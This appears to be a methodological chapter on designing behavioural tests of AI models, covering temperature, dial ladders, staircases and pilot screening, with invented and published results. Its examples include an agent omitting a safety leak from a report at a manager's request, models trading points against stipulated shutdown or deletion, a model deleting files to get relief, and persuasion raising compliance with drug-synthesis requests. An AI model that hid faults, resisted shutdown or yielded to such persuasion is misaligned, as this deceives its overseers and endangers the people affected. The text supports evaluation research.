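Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, can make a one-sided scenario look more balanced, but it doesn't change which option the model favors. The model divides its scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. For a choice between two letters, this divides the log-odds by the same number, so the model almost always picks the higher-scoring letter at temperatures near 0 and picks each letter close to 50% of the time at high temperatures.

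Temperature does not change which letter the model prefers, and two letters with equal scores stay equal. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) states formally that temperature does not move the boundary between decisions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), varying the temperature of Llama-3.3-70B between 0 and 1 barely changed its ranking of 15 countries.

Raising the temperature moves the baseline towards 50%, but it also weakens the cue's effect. Suppose a model takes an action in 1% of runs at temperature 1, and a cue raises the log-odds of the action by 1. The baseline log-odds against the action are 4.6, so the cue's shift is about a fifth of the shift needed to reach 50%. A temperature of T divides both numbers by T, so the ratio stays the same.

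| Temperature | Baseline rate | Rate with the cue | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.7% | 1,008 |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | about 620 |
| 10 | 39% | 41% | about 6,500 |

At temperature 2, the test is somewhat more sensitive, but it still takes over nine times as many runs as a scenario with a real 50% baseline at temperature 1, which takes 66. At temperature 10, far above normal use, the baseline looks close to indifference, but the cue is harder to detect than it was at the start. The calculation applies to single-letter answers. In a longer response, temperature affects every word, so it can also change the reasoning behind the decision.

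A baseline rate depends on the temperature. A rate of 20% at temperature 1 becomes 12% at 0.7, which would put the scenario outside a target range of 15% to 85%. The evaluator should use the temperature at which the model normally runs, and keep it the same with and without the cue. Some models don't allow this choice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro have no temperature control. To bring the model closer to indifference, the evaluator has to change the scenario rather than the temperature.

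## Adjusting stakes or difficulty until the baseline is uncertain

If the model's baseline is near 0% or 100%, the evaluator can change the scenario until its decisions are less one-sided. In the factory test, the evaluator could use a fault less serious than the failed pressure valve but more serious than the faded floor marking. The dial is the feature that the evaluator varies to move the baseline, in this case the seriousness of the fault. Titration means changing the dial in steps until the baseline rate reaches a chosen range.

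A valve and a floor marking differ in many ways besides seriousness, so it is better to keep the fault the same and change a number. For example, the failed check could always be a leaking water pipe, with only the size of the leak, in litres per day, varying.

### Choosing a dial

A good adjustment changes only one consideration. For example, a bigger leak does more damage, but it may also cost more to repair and be easier for the next inspector to notice, and either could affect what the agent reports. The scenario can hold these constant by stating the repair cost and the date of the next inspection.

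Raising the stakes or difficulty should also move the baseline steadily in one direction, and far enough to be useful. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, set similar conditions for written investor profiles that make a model more averse to losses or more inclined to follow a crowd. The model's response has to increase with the strength of the profile, cover the range of interest, stay stable across repeated measurements, and agree with related measurements.

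Finally, the cue's effect should be about the same size at every level of stakes or difficulty. Otherwise, adjusting the level also changes the effect that the evaluator wants to measure. Money is therefore a bad choice of stakes when the cue is itself a payment. Suppose refusing costs the agent's company $1,000 at one setting and $100,000 at another, and the cue is a $5,000 bonus for complying. The bonus multiplies the total at stake by 6 at the low setting but by only 1.05 at the high one. If the model responds to proportional differences, and its log-odds of complying rise by one for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the total, the bonus raises them by 1.8 at the low setting and 0.05 at the high one. An evaluator who tested only the high setting might conclude that the model ignores payments.

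Other dials have similar conflicts with other cues.

| Dial | Effect on omission | Main weakness | Cues likely to interact with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | A larger harm makes it rarer | Often changes repair costs and visibility too | Requests to conceal something |
| Cost of refusing | A higher cost makes it more common | The cost is already an incentive | Payments and penalties |
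| Strength of the evidence | Weaker evidence makes it more common | The model may ask for more information instead of choosing | Claims of expert knowledge |
| Clarity of the rule | A vaguer rule makes it more common | Hard to divide into even steps | Instructions that interpret the rule |

It usually makes sense to vary the size of the harm when the cue is a payment, and how bad the consequences of refusing are when the cue is a claim of authority. A vague rule can also produce real uncertainty, as Chun and Elkins' borderline cases suggested, but an evaluator would struggle to say how much vaguer one version is than another.

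The manager's request to omit the leak may look more suspicious when the leak is large, so changing the leak's size may also change the cue's effect. The evaluator can check by adding the cue at every leak size and comparing how much it shifts the model's decisions.

### A fixed ladder

The simplest procedure uses a ladder, a set of evenly spaced dial settings called rungs, and runs the scenario equally often on each.

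1. Use short pilots to find one setting where the model nearly always takes the action and one where it almost never does.
2. Place three to five rungs between them.
3. Run the matched twin, the copy without the cue, the same number of times on every rung. Mix the rungs in random order, in case the model or its software changes during the test.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the results and find the setting where it crosses 50%.
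5. Repeat the runs with the cue on every rung, and see how far the crossing has moved.

The following results are invented. The evaluator runs the factory agent on each of five rungs, 100 times without the manager's message and 100 times with it.

| Leak (litres per day) | Omission rate without the message | Omission rate with the message | Shift (points) | Push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
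| 10 | 97% | 99% | +2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 90% | 97% | +7 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 62% | 84% | +22 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 31% | 58% | +27 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 6% | 21% | +15 | 1.4 |

The curve assumes that the log-odds of omission fall in a straight line as the leak grows:

log-odds of omission = a − b × leak

Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most likely. For the runs without the message, a is 5.17 and b is 0.153. The fitted curve gives omission rates of 97, 89, 64, 28 and 8%, all within about three percentage points of the observed rates, so a straight line in log-odds describes the data reasonably well. The indifference point is where the log-odds are zero, at a leak of a / b, or about 34 litres per day.

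The evaluator then fits both sets of runs together, with the same slope for each and an extra term for the message. That term, the push, is 1.20 log-odds. Dividing the push by the slope (1.20 / 0.153) gives a shift in the indifference point of about 8 litres, with a 95% interval of about 5.5 to 10 litres. With the message, the agent treats a 42-litre leak as it would treat a 34-litre leak without it.

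The movement is easier to interpret than the shift, because the shift ranges from 2 to 27 points even though the push is nearly the same on every rung. An evaluator who had tested only the 10-litre leak would have seen a rise from 97% to 99%, which could easily be chance.

If a model answers with a single letter, the temperature also doesn't affect the movement, because it divides the push and the slope by the same number.

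However, the movement is only as reliable as the slope estimate. If the dial barely affects the model, the evaluator divides the push by a slope close to zero, and the result can be enormous and almost meaningless. Movements in litres and dollars also can't be compared directly.

The ladder also tests the assumption that the push is constant. In the table, the push stays between 1.1 and 1.4, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. If the message instead acted as an override, making the agent obey without further thought in 30% of runs, omission would rise from 6% to 34% on the 50-litre rung and from 97% to 98% on the 10-litre rung. These rises correspond to pushes of 2.1 and 0.4, which a single movement in litres would summarize poorly.

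### An up-down staircase

A staircase uses the result of each run to choose the setting for the next.

1. Start at any setting, for example a leak of 10 litres.
2. Run the scenario once, in a fresh conversation.
3. If the agent omits the leak, make it 10 litres larger. If the agent reports the leak, make it 10 litres smaller.
4. Repeat many times, discard the early runs, and average the settings of the rest.

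Small leaks usually lead to a step up and large ones to a step down, so the setting soon moves back and forth around the indifference point. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance where that point is.

The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on a physical stimulus. In a hearing test, for example, each tone can be fainter if the listener heard the previous one and louder if not. *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments* (Steele-Feldman and Anderson, 2013) traces choice titration to a 1949 paper by R. C. Oldfield on recording sensory thresholds.

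James Mazur popularised titration for choices between rewards in 1984. An animal chooses between a standard key, which always delivers the same amount of food after the same delay, and an adjusting key, on which the experimenter varies either the amount or the delay. Each block begins with forced trials that expose the animal to both keys, followed by two free choices. If the animal chooses the adjusting key both times, the experimenter makes that key's reward worse; if it chooses the standard key both times, the experimenter makes the adjusting key's reward better. If it chooses each key once, the adjusting key stays the same. Researchers take the average setting late in the experiment as the indifference point, and use many such points to work out how quickly a reward loses value with delay.

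### Why a staircase can stop in the wrong place

That average can be wrong even if the subject is unbiased. Steele-Feldman and Anderson treated the setting as a random walk, a position that moves up or down by chance at each step, and calculated how often it would be at each value. The average is correct if the subject always takes the better option, but it is often wrong when choices are probabilistic, and those are the choices an evaluator is looking for.

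For example, suppose an agent's log-odds of omitting a leak of L litres are 1.5 × ln(30 / L), so its indifference point is 30 litres. At 20 litres the agent omits the leak 65% of the time, and each omission moves the staircase back up. At 40 litres it reports the leak only 61% of the time, so the staircase is less likely to move back down. The staircase therefore drifts further above 30 than below it. It also has more room above, because the leak size has a minimum (10 litres in this example) and no maximum. In the long run the settings average about 34 litres, and running the staircase for longer doesn't remove the error.

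Experimenters can measure the bias in animals by giving both keys identical rewards, so that they know the correct value. In Mazur's 1984 experiment the adjusting key settled about 15% above that value, and in a 1995 experiment with starlings the error was about 33%. Two other experiments found errors in the opposite direction, which Steele-Feldman and Anderson's models can't explain. Mazur proposed dividing later results by the error measured with identical rewards. But in Steele-Feldman and Anderson's simulations, the bias changed differently when the rewards were not identical, so this correction would often fail.

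Some experiments raise or lower the setting by a fixed percentage, which makes it drift down slowly when there are equal numbers of upward and downward steps. For example, raising 30 litres by 10% and then lowering the result by 10% gives 29.7. Experiments with rats that used this rule consistently stopped too low. Multiplying and dividing by the same factor prevents this drift but can still leave a bias.

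Starting each run in a fresh conversation removes one source of error, because the language model has no memory of earlier settings. In the simulations, the bias usually grew when the subject relied on a long memory. But the imaginary agent above also has no memory, and its staircase still stops too high.

Two remedies take little extra work. The evaluator can fit a curve to all the runs in the staircase instead of averaging the settings. The fit uses the omission rate at each setting, so it matters much less that the staircase used some settings more often than others. For the agent above, the curve should use the logarithm of the leak. The evaluator can also hold the setting fixed at the estimated indifference point and retest it, as Steele-Feldman and Anderson advise. They knew of no animal experiment that had done this, but for a language model it might take only 100 more runs.

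### Choosing each setting from a fitted curve

An adaptive method uses all the results so far, not only the last one, to choose the next setting.

1. Run a small batch at each of a few widely spaced settings.
2. Fit a curve to every run so far.
3. Calculate which setting would reduce the uncertainty about the indifference point most.
4. Run a batch at that setting and fit the curve again.
5. Stop when the margin of error falls below a limit fixed in advance, and retest the final setting with fresh runs.

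This approach also comes from psychophysics. QUEST, a method that Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, places each trial at the current best estimate of the threshold.

Testing close to the indifference point can considerably reduce the number of runs needed. In the leak ladder, the evaluator used 500 runs without the message to locate the indifference point to within about 1.6 litres. About 250 runs would have given the same precision if all of them had been close to that point, because the runs at 10 and 50 litres contributed little to the estimate.

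The evaluator also needs to estimate the slope, and runs at the indifference point provide almost no information about it. The most informative settings for estimating the slope and the indifference point together are those with rates of about 82% and 18%, which in this example are leaks of 24 and 44 litres.

An adaptive method depends more heavily on the assumed curve. It may spend nearly all its runs in a narrow region and miss that the omission rate rises again at a much larger leak. It can also fail to produce an estimate early on, when every run below some setting ends in omission and every run above it ends in a report, because the most likely curve is then infinitely steep. Bayesian versions such as QUEST avoid this by starting with a rough guess about where the curve lies.

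A fixed ladder is the better default for short text scenarios, where runs are cheap, because it shows the whole response curve. An adaptive method is more attractive when each run is a long agent task that costs several dollars. A plain staircase is useful mainly for finding the right region before starting one of the other two procedures.

### Pain and pleasure as a dial

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, ran an early ladder of this kind on nine language models. They told each model to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and it earned the number it chose. They also told it that choosing 3 would bring a "momentary feeling of pain" of a stated intensity. They used ten numerical levels and eight verbal ones, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", with 50 runs at each level. In another version, choosing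 2 brought pleasure. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

Keeling and colleagues took the idea from animal studies, such as those showing that hermit crabs abandon a good shell only at a higher electric voltage than a poor one. They wanted to know whether a model would give up points once the stated pain became severe enough, and did not claim that the models feel anything. They calculated the switch point as the pain level where the fitted curve crosses 50%. This is the indifference point, although here the stated pain is also the incentive under study, with no separate cue.

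The table shows the results for the numerical pain scale. The third column is calculated from the slope and gives the number of pain levels over which the rate of choosing 3 would fall from 85% to 15%.

| Model | Change in log-odds of choosing 3, per pain level | Levels from 85% to 15% | Did the majority switch within the scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.79 | 1.2 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | −1.61 | 2.2 | Yes |
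| Command R+ | −1.46 | 2.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.18 | 2.9 | No, it mostly avoided pain at every level |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.86 | 4.0 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.11 | 32 | No |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | No trend | – | No, they avoided pain at every level |

Only Command R+ switched in all four versions of the game, which covered pain and pleasure on both scales. GPT-4o also switched for pleasure on both scales, and GPT-4o mini did so on the verbal scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 never switched. They avoided even the mildest pain and chose points over even the most intense pleasure.

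Rungs can be hard to choose when the slope is very steep or very shallow. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the usable range spans little more than one pain level, so a ladder of whole numbers may contain only one rung with an uncertain baseline. The pain level hardly affects Llama 3.1 8B, so a ladder of ten levels would not take it from one end of the range to the other.

### Jumps and fixed rules

At each level of the verbal pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet either always chose points or always avoided the pain, so Keeling and colleagues couldn't fit a curve. An evaluator who finds such a jump can add more closely spaced levels around it. If the choices still switch abruptly, the model is behaving like one that always takes its preferred action, and no setting will give an uncertain baseline.

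The ladder can still measure a cue in that case. Suppose an agent's omissions stop somewhere between 30 and 40 litres without the message, and between 40 and 50 with it. The message has raised the switching point by less than 20 litres, and finer rungs would narrow that range.

Some models have no pain intensity at which their choice switches. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave the same game to Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google. It reliably chose 3 when the prompt didn't mention pain and almost never chose 3 when the prompt did, however intense the pain. A rule such as "avoid anything painful" would produce this pattern. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may impose such a rule and hide a more graded response, though they can't confirm this from their data.

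Including an intensity level of zero helps show what the model is reacting to. If a model avoids an option that brings "shutdown" of intensity zero, it is probably reacting to the word. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) included a zero level when it replaced pain with stakes such as shutdown, deletion, human oversight and free time. It tested 48 model-stake pairs, each with 50 runs at eleven levels. Only 15 pairs had a switch point within the scale, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

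An evaluator should therefore expect that adjusting many variables will not work. If the baseline stays at 0% or 100% at every level of one variable, the evaluator can try changing a different consideration. In the pain game, for instance, the evaluator could leave the pain unchanged and make option 3 worth 300 points. If that fails too, the evaluator should report that the model has no indifference point within the range tested.

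### Preferences that do not follow the ladder

A model may not rank the levels of a verbal scale the way the evaluator does. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of runs when the pain was "extremely intense", but in fewer than a tenth when it was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues think some models misread the order of the scale. Numbers are less ambiguous, which is one reason to prefer a scale in litres to one that runs from "minor" to "severe".

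Careful wording does not fully solve the problem. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built ladders of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the last. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, human reviewers flagged 35 for revision, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step clearly improved one property. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed. The researchers then had models choose between each statement and each of 30 fixed alternatives, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. A model with consistent preferences should choose each statement at least as often as the one before it.

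On average, only 59.5% of the seven-point curves never reversed. The share ranged from 10.1% for a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Nano's share from 25.3% to 58.2%. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The evaluator therefore has to test the rungs in the scenario's actual decision, because asking a model to rank them is not enough to validate a dial.

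The standard of no reversals is strict, since a curve fails if it has even one small dip. With 20 random runs per rung, even the leak ladder would show a reversal about one time in ten, although the agent's underlying rates fall steadily. Ajayi and colleagues used temperature 0, so chance probably explains fewer of their reversals. But the general trend was usually sound, and the best-fitting curve without reversals accounted for 93% of the variation on average. This is more reassuring for an evaluator who fits a curve to five or more rungs than for one who compares only two.

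The test is also too lenient in one respect, because it doesn't penalize flat curves, which never reverse. Changing the stakes or difficulty needs to move the baseline, and to do so in a consistent direction. The average curves for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the highest score, were notably flat.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that most choice rates were close to 0 or 1. A temperature of 0 makes such rates likely whatever the model's preferences, so the result doesn't show how many rungs would have had an uncertain baseline at a normal temperature. For the same reason, repeating runs at temperature 0 is a poor way to look for an indifference point.

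The order of the options can also outweigh the effect of a dial. *The Pain Axis* (2026) altered the internal activity of three Qwen 2.5 models so that they expressed pain, and gave them a button to end it. The dial was what a model gave up by pressing the button, which was raised by offering increasingly valuable alternatives. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) re-examined this kind of choice and found that a model deleted files to get relief in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described the relief first, but in only 9.4% when it came second. The gap is about 3 log-odds, equal to two rungs of the leak ladder. The two orders would give very different indifference points, so each needs its own curve.

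### One setting for every model, or one for each

An evaluator testing several models can use the same stakes and difficulty for all of them or adjust these for each model. Using the same setting keeps the text identical, so any difference in behaviour comes from the models. This is the right choice for learning how each model behaves in a specific situation, such as a 50-litre leak.

Using the same setting for every model will often leave some at a ceiling or a floor. In the 2024 experiment, three of the nine models avoided pain at every level, so no single level would have given all nine an uncertain baseline.

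Tuning the leak size separately for each model gives every test a good chance of detecting the effect of the manager's message. If one model is indifferent at 20 litres and another at 50, the evaluator can test each at its own setting. But the two models then face different situations. If the message has a larger effect on the second model, the cause may be the model itself or the fact that it was asked to hide a larger leak. Separate tuning also hides the fact that the second model omits much larger leaks without any encouragement, which may matter more than how it responds to the message.

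The best compromise for comparing models is usually to run one wide ladder on all of them, with and without the cue. Every model gets the same texts, and each is likely to have at least one or two rungs where its baseline is uncertain. The evaluator can report each model's indifference point and how far the cue moves it, although comparing these shifts between models with different baselines needs further care. Five rungs with 100 runs in each condition come to 1,000 runs per model, or 10,000 for ten models. If that is too many, the evaluator can run a short common ladder without the cue, then add the cue only on the rungs near each model's indifference point.

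Whichever approach evaluators take, they should fix the setting before any runs with the cue. If they keep adjusting it after seeing those results, they may stop at the setting where chance made the shift largest.

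## Selecting scenarios by pilot results without biasing the comparison

An evaluator can also screen scenarios instead of adjusting them, by piloting a large pool of finished scenarios and running the test only on those whose baseline falls in a chosen range. Screening suits scenarios with no single feature that can be adjusted to shift the baseline, such as dilemmas that depend on several facts at once. It also suits scenarios written by other people that the evaluator doesn't want to alter. If one scenario in five passes, the evaluator needs a pool of 300 to get 60 usable ones.

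Screening can also bias the comparison, because the evaluator chooses scenarios based on a model's behaviour and then measures its behaviour on those same scenarios. A careless screen can produce an apparent shift when the cue has no effect, or hide a real one.

### A screen on actions under pressure

Reblitz-Richardson screened a pool of moral scenarios on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each scenario offers two to four options and gives the model a reason to break a norm, such as a hospital administrator's bonus for short waiting times. The model has to act in one conversation, and in another it reads the same facts about somebody else and judges which option is right.

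To pass, a scenario needed a stable judgment: the model's most probable answer was also the majority answer among eight samples. The model also had to choose the violation in 15% to 85% of 32 runs under pressure. An added rule admitted scenarios above 85% if the model had judged that following the norm was right, because its choices then clearly contradicted its judgment.

Of the 208 scenarios in the four main groups, 74 passed. All 74 had mixed outcomes, so the added rule admitted none of them. Another 74 failed because the model's judgment was unstable, 38 because the model rarely or never chose the violation, and 22 because it chose the violation but had also judged it right. Most failures came from the model's judgment rather than from how often it chose the violation. A test that measures only a shift in actions doesn't need a stable judgment and might keep many more scenarios from the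 same pool.

The study also ran each scenario's matched twin and a positive control, a cue so strong that a working test should detect it. The control was a direct order from the model's operator to commit the violation.

The main analysis added variants of the original scenarios and a few scenarios from a fifth group, which brought the screened set to 136. It counted a contradiction if the model judged another option right but then chose the violation in most of the 32 runs.

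| Version | Scenarios with a contradiction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched twin | 10% | 4% to 18% |
| Incentive | 19% | 11% to 28% |
| Direct order | 58% | 50% to 65% |

On the 100 scenarios with a usable result in both versions, the incentive added 10 points (interval 0 to 19), which is barely distinguishable from no effect. The probabilities of the option letters give a finer measure and a clearer result. When the model acted, the incentive raised the average probability of the violation from 28% to 44%. It also raised the probability that the model judged the violation right, from 16% to 26%. The rise in action exceeded the rise in judgment by 5.4 points (2.1 to 8.6).

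This screen used actions under pressure, which is the cued condition, so the retained scenarios were in the middle of the scale with the incentive present. Their twins averaged 28%, which can include many twins close to zero. An evaluator who wants near-indifference baselines can use the same limits of 15% and 85%, but has to apply them to the twins.

Reblitz-Richardson calls the result "a rate on an outcome-selected subset, not a prevalence on the panel", so the 19% doesn't mean that OLMo-3 acts against its judgment in about one situation in five. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that the range itself favours a high figure, because in many of the scenarios it keeps, the violation has a roughly even chance of getting a majority.

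### How a screen on cued runs builds in the result

Suppose an evaluator has 200 factory scenarios in which the agent omits a fault 2% of the time. The manager's message raises the rate to 40% in 20 of them and has no effect in the other 180. If the evaluator keeps only scenarios with omission rates between 15% and 85% in runs with the message, they will keep the 20 and drop almost all the rest. The average shift is 38 percentage points among the retained scenarios, compared with 3.8 over the whole pool.

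Fresh runs don't correct this, because the 38-point shift is real in those 20 scenarios. The mistake is to report it as the message's usual effect. The same screen also discards scenarios where the message has the opposite effect. If the message makes the agent suspicious and lowers its omission rate from 50% to 5% in some scenarios, those scenarios fall below the range and are excluded.

Screening scenarios on cued runs can show an effect when the cue has none. Reblitz-Richardson gave 586 scenarios to five models, read the letter probabilities directly, and screened each model's scenarios on its own actions under pressure. A later analysis in the study shows that the comparison with the twins depends on this selection, although the study initially says it doesn't. The study also applied the same screen to the twins and reversed the comparison, subtracting the result under pressure from the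 result on the twin. If the incentive does nothing, both screens should produce the same difference.

The table shows how much more action rose than judgment, in percentage points. The fourth column is calculated by subtraction from the study's figures.

| Model | All 586 scenarios | Screened under pressure | Screened on the twins, reversed | Difference between the screens (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
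| OLMo-3-7B | 1.8 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 7.3 (3.3 to 11.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 10.0 | −4.3 | 14.3 (11.2 to 17.3) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.5 | −0.4 (−5.4 to 4.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | −0.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | −0.1 (−5.0 to 4.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.8 | 18.7 | 10.4 | 8.3 (−2.8 to 19.5) |

Selection accounts for all of the incentive's apparent effect on Tulu 3. The model shows no effect without the screen and a difference of 5.1 points with it (interval 2.3 to 7.9), but the reversed comparison gives as large a difference in favour of the twins. For OLMo-3 and Llama, an effect remains after the correction. The data for Qwen are inconclusive.

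The 5.1 points probably come from the wording, since this analysis drew no samples and so has no sampling error. Replacing one sentence with another shifts a model's probabilities slightly in an unpredictable direction, whatever the sentences mean. Selecting scenarios by their results on the pressured text therefore favours those where the wording happened to push the model towards the violation. The twin is worded differently, so it doesn't get the same push.

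The last column is a test of whether there is an effect, but a poor estimate of its size. If the incentive works equally well in both sets of scenarios, it increases one difference and reduces the other, so the column includes its effect twice. The correction was also planned only after the screened results were in, though before it was calculated.

The positive control passed on all five models, with the order adding 50 to 62 points, so the measure can detect a large change. The interval around the null result shows whether it could also have detected a small one. For Tulu 3, that interval rules out effects above about 1 point across the 586 scenarios.

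### Reusing the pilot as the baseline

An evaluator who screens on runs without the cue can make a different mistake by reusing the pilot results as the baseline in the test. This biases the shift through regression to the mean, the tendency of a result that was extreme partly by chance to be less extreme the next time.

In a hypothetical pool of 200 scenarios, the agent omits the fault 5% of the time in 150 scenarios and 50% of the time in the other 50. The evaluator runs each scenario 10 times without the manager's message and keeps those with 2 to 8 omissions (20% to 80%).

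A scenario with a true rate of 5% has an 8.6% chance of producing between 2 and 8 omissions, so about 13 of the 150 such scenarios pass. Nearly all of the scenarios outside this group pass.

| True rate | Scenarios in the pool | Retained | Average in the pilot | Average in fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 13 | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 50 | 49 | 50% | 50% |
| All | 200 | 62 | 44% | 41% |

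Of the 62 scenarios, 13 passed only because their pilot counts were unusually high, and their omission rate returns to 5% in the next runs. The average over all 62 therefore falls from 44% to 41% even without an added cue. If the evaluator then tests a message by comparing its results with the pilot, a message with no effect appears to reduce omissions by 3 points, and one that raises omissions by 3 points appears to have no effect.

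The direction of the error depends on the pool. If the 150 one-sided scenarios had a true rate of 95%, the average would rise from 56% to 59%, and a message with no influence would seem to have a small effect. If the pool had equal numbers of scenarios at both extremes, the errors would cancel in the average but remain in every scenario, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know where the cue works best.

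Longer pilots reduce the number of scenarios that pass by chance. With 30 runs and the same range, fewer than one of the 150 scenarios would do so, but scenarios with true rates just below 20% will still sometimes pass.

### A procedure that avoids both errors

The evaluator needs to select the scenarios using one set of data and measure the shift using another. The procedure for the factory test could run as follows.

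1. Before the pilot, write down the range, the number of pilot runs and the smallest number of scenarios that the test needs.
2. Write one version of each scenario with the manager's message and two matched twins with different neutral messages, for example about parking and about the canteen.
3. Pilot the parking version 20 to 30 times and keep the scenarios in the range.
4. Set the pilot results aside.
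5. Run the canteen version and the version with the manager's message afresh, the same number of times each and in mixed order.
6. Calculate the shift in each scenario, then average the shifts.
7. Publish the dropped scenarios with their pilot rates.

The second twin deals with the accidents of wording that distorted the screening of Tulu 3. Screening on a single twin has the same fault as screening on the cued version, but in the opposite direction. In the table above, it would have made the incentive seem to restrain Tulu 3 by 5.5 points. Neither the canteen message nor the manager's message was used in the selection, so accidents of wording in the parking message can't bias the comparison between them. Adding the second twin takes some writing but no extra runs.

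Setting aside the pilot runs also wastes little compute. In the example, the pilot takes 2,000 runs, while testing 62 scenarios 100 times in each condition takes 12,400. If each run is a long agent task, the evaluator can instead split the uncued runs at random, using one half to select scenarios and the other to measure the baseline.

Some retained scenarios will have a baseline outside the range when the evaluator measures it again. They should stay in the analysis, because removing them would mean selecting on the measurement itself, which the fresh runs were meant to prevent. An evaluator who wants fewer such scenarios can screen twice, as long as they then measure the baseline with another batch of runs.

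The evaluator should fix the range before any runs with the cue. Before writing any scenarios, Reblitz-Richardson registered the range and a requirement for at least 60 passing scenarios from at least three of the four main groups. Only 55 of the first 160 passed, so Reblitz-Richardson added another batch, which brought the total to 74 of 208. Adding scenarios to reach a set number is harmless if the decision to add them depends on the count and not on the size of the effect.

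The unit of inference is the scenario, because running one scenario a hundred times gives a precise estimate for that scenario but little information about others. Suppose the true shift varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 62 scenarios and 100 runs per condition, the 95% margin on the average shift is about 5 points either way. If the evaluator treats all 6,200 runs per condition as independent, the calculated margin is less than 2 points, which is far too narrow. Doubling the runs per scenario barely changes the true margin, while doubling the number of scenarios reduces it to under 4 points.

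The evaluator can calculate the margin with a bootstrap over scenarios. The evaluator draws 62 scenarios at random from the 62, allowing repeats, recalculates the average shift, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Screening leaves fewer scenarios, so subgroups quickly become too small to interpret. Among Reblitz-Richardson's fairness scenarios, the contradiction rate was 0% in the 11 that Claude wrote and 38% in the 13 that GPT wrote. On the probability-based measure, the two sets scored 13 and 22 points, with overlapping intervals. Counting majorities had made a modest difference look all-or-nothing. The study's first pilot had six to twelve usable scenarios per group, and the differences it showed between groups disappeared in the larger panel.

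Readers need access to the dropped scenarios to see how screening changed the mix and to judge whether the retained scenarios are typical. Screens rarely remove all types of scenario equally. In the same study, 25 of 56 scenarios about honest reporting passed, but only 11 of 40 about fairness. Other evaluators need the dropped scenarios too, because a set that works for one model may not work for the next. Only 23 of the 118 scenarios in Llama's screened set were also in OLMo-3's. For Qwen, only 8% of the pool passed, and the study estimates that it would take about 1,700 new scenarios to settle whether the incentive affects that model.

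### Piloting requests for a persuasion test

Researchers at the Wharton School used a pilot without persuasion cues to choose requests that models sometimes refuse. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether familiar persuasion techniques make three reasoning models more willing to help make regulated substances. The researchers grouped substances from official lists by pharmacological category and ran the pilot on every candidate. They then drew one substance per category, six in total, from a band where models neither always refused nor always complied.

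The researchers paired every persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. For the authority technique, for example, a famous scientist makes the request in one version and a stranger in the other. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, technique and version, or 126,000 in all. Compliance was 35.3% with the controls and 51.3% with persuasion. It was higher with persuasion for all 21 combinations of model and technique, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

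This design avoids both selection errors. The researchers ran the pilot before any persuasion, so they couldn't use it to favour substances on which persuasion works, and they used newly run controls for the comparison. Starting from official lists also makes the choice of requests easier to check than picking them by hand would. The band needs numerical limits before anyone can repeat the procedure, since a substance with a 1% compliance rate also fits the description "neither always refused nor always complied". Six substances are also a small sample of requests, however many conversations the researchers ran on each.

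*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, shows what can happen without screening baselines. It tested the same seven techniques on GPT-4o mini and reports no such screening. The table lists its compliance rates for a request to insult the user next to the 2026 rates.

| Technique | 2025, control | 2025, persuasion | 2026, control | 2026, persuasion |
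|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

In 2025, social proof, the claim that most others have agreed, produced the smallest shift in compliance, at 6 points. Its control rate was already 90%, so the shift could not have exceeded 10 points. In log-odds, its effect was about 1.0, similar to that of liking, which raised compliance by 22 points from a lower baseline. In 2026, with a control rate of 57%, social proof produced the third-largest shift.

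The control rates were less extreme in 2026, ranging from 19% to 57% instead of 2% to 90%. The screen may have helped, but the request, the models and the wording changed too. Each 2026 figure also averages 18 combinations of model and substance, which would narrow the range even without the screen.

Even so, the controls differ by up to 38 points with the same six substances, so the text around a request evidently moves the baseline a long way. A pilot of the bare request can't predict the baseline of each full prompt, so an evaluator should pilot each control prompt.

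### Flagging results near the floor

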